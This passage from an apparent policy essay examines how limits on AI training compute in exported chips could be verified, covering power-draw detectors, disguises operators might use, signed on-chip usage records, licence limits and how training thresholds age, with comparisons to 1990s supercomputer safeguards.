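| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% detected |
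| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | At least 96% detected, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods | 87% detected within a day |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of periods detected |

These results are good for methods that work without inspecting the program, but most of the experiments were small. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, and so did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. The researchers also devised the disguises themselves, and a government with months to prepare might find better ones.

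The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found for hiding a training run from the data-centre meter needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, measured on a very small model. At that rate, the 30-day run would take 58 days. But 13% of the runs disguised this way escaped detection for a whole day, and nearly all of those would have escaped longer monitoring too. The meter detects a rhythm in the site's power draw. Some permitted work has the same rhythm, and equipment that smooths the power draw could hide it.

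False alarms multiply with the number of chips. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate, a site using 10,000 chips for inference would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any time. An inspector could monitor a random sample instead. If a hidden run used a tenth of the chips, probes on 30 of them would include at least one of the run's chips with a probability of 96%:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

At Kimpson's rate, these 30 probes would raise about 80 false alarms a day, although that rate is based on a single alarm, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The buyer must also not know which chips the inspector is watching, and somebody has to install the probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expected their method to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, which revives the old argument about foreigners in the computer room.

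Kimpson's method can fail if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work, because the monitor then learns to accept training. In his tests, the monitor then missed hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so the inspector had no sign that anything was wrong.

### Measuring the size of a run

All four studies examine whether a chip is being used for training, but the invented condition allows training up to a limit. A buyer could admit to training and understate the amount.

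Power readings are less useful for checking the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work more cheaply than the inspector expects and spend the saved energy on hidden work. In simplified form:

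hidden operations ≤ (highest energy an honest run could use − energy the declared work really used) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. From measurements on A100 chips, they calculated how much computing an operator could hide, as a share of everything the machine could do at full speed. If the same shares held for the 10,000 H200s, whose full-speed capacity is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, the amounts would be:

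| What the inspector has | Share of capacity | Hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Power readings, a schedule the researchers constructed | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Power readings and the strictest extra checks | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first share exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The second share is more realistic, and it would be enough to hide a whole training run of the forbidden size. For the third, the inspector has to repeat the declared work under the same conditions and compare the energy used, so the buyer would have to hand over its programs.

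A ban on all training would be easier to check than a limit on its size, because the inspector could use detectors to look for any training without having to measure it. But a ban would rule out even small training jobs, and the buyer might still run inference for someone else's reinforcement learning.

### Signed records and limits inside the chip

The chip itself could count its operations. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe meters that track clock cycles or other signs of activity. A signed usage record would work roughly as follows:

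1. A protected part of the chip counts the operations.
2. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip combines the count, its serial number and the random number, and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware.
4. The inspector checks the signature, which would fail if anyone had changed the record.

The random number stops the buyer from resending an old record. An inspector in the 1990s had to trust that the buyer's staff had not edited the logs, and a signed record would remove much of that problem. It could also reveal little about the buyer's business, since a single total contains no programs or data.

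The total would not show whether the chip had been training, because each of the 10,000 chips performs about 10²¹ operations over the 30 days and could perform as many while answering customers. O'Gara and colleagues discuss ways to get more detailed evidence. One, proposed earlier, is to save copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector could compare these copies and see that a run at one site had continued from a model begun at another. Another technique, confidential computing, might let a buyer prove particular facts about a program without revealing the rest.

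Rahman and Tajdari say such a system would need readings that the buyer cannot alter, signed transmission, and proof that the chip is running the genuine monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, protected readings and monitoring software of this kind do not exist yet. Signed records therefore have no error rates to compare with those of the detectors.

Chips could also enforce a limit. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal by Petrie for built-in software that would let a chip operate only with a valid licence. A licence for a fixed number of operations would resemble the monthly cap on processor time in the 1996 safeguards. It would be a hard control, because the chip would stop whether or not anyone read its records. But to keep the cluster below 10²⁵ operations a month, each chip would have to stop after 10²¹, which would also stop ordinary inference.

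A more selective limit would let a chip exchange data at high speed with only a small, fixed group of other chips. Goodman and colleagues suggested a similar limit for transputer boards. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while many inference jobs need only a few. The limit would mostly slow large runs rather than prevent them, and it would do little against reinforcement learning, because much of that work can easily be divided among small groups of chips.

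### A few hundred machines and millions of chips

In 1992 Goodman and colleagues counted just over 300 of Cray's main supercomputers in use, nearly 100 smaller Crays, and 300 to 400 parallel machines shipped by Intel. Officials could keep track of that many machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million, so monitoring those three companies would leave out most of the world's AI computing.

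Goodman and colleagues recommended greatly reducing controls on any technology that had sold 100,000 units or more, unless there were compelling reasons to keep them. Commerce approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China alone in about six months. By their rule, controlling individual chips is hopeless without a new way to track them.

But one chip cannot train a large model in a useful time. The H200 in the example would take about 790 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If sites are counted instead of chips, 16 million H100s would fill at most 1,600 clusters of 10,000, which is not far from the 1,100 machines that the supercomputer maker Convex had in use in 1992. Large clusters also need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. The comparison is less reassuring if buyers can divide a training run among smaller sites.

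Under the old safeguards, the supercomputer maker's staff could help to supervise the machine, but a large cloud company runs its data centre with its own engineers. The chip maker may not know what the chips are doing, and it has no staff on site to withdraw. The users may be in other countries and may have rented the chips through an intermediary, so even a perfect inspection of the building would not identify them.

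Other changes since the supercomputer era make inspection easier. Nvidia and AMD design the American chips that China wants, so adding a meter to a few designs could reach every future buyer. A chip could also report its readings automatically, without a foreigner present, as Goodman and colleagues had hoped supercomputers in Russia would. But the meters would not cover chips from Chinese makers or the H200s that buyers already have.

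### How an AI limit would age

Officials raised the old limits from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002 because computers became faster. A limit on AI training would also come under pressure to rise. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. Many others will soon be able to manage training runs that only a few companies can manage today.

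But a fixed limit on AI training can also become too loose, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, some of them far less, and that they included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

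The figures cover all of training. McCandlish confirmed that they include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Even so, a licence that banned runs above 10²⁶ operations would have permitted some of the best models of 2026.

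McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that regulators start at 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI, the European Union already uses that level to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The recommendation is more credible because it would add to Anthropic's own obligations.

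The limit would probably not stop the improvements in training methods that make it outdated. Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing their developers had needed to discover them. He concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing.

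In 1995 Goodman and colleagues expected the range of workable supercomputer thresholds to close as improvements in ordinary computers raised its lower limit. For AI training, the lower limit rises as more buyers become able to perform any given number of operations, and the upper limit also falls as training a dangerous model takes fewer operations.

Officials could limit a model's measured ability instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss any ability a model gained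 at that stage. An inspector would also have to test the model itself, which is more intrusive than reading a usage total.

Changing a limit on AI training would be harder than changing the supercomputer threshold was. Raising the threshold could free supercomputer buyers from their conditions, which no buyer would object to, but lowering an AI training limit would place new restrictions on companies that already had their chips. The licence would have to let officials lower the limit later, and the buyer would have to agree to this before delivery.
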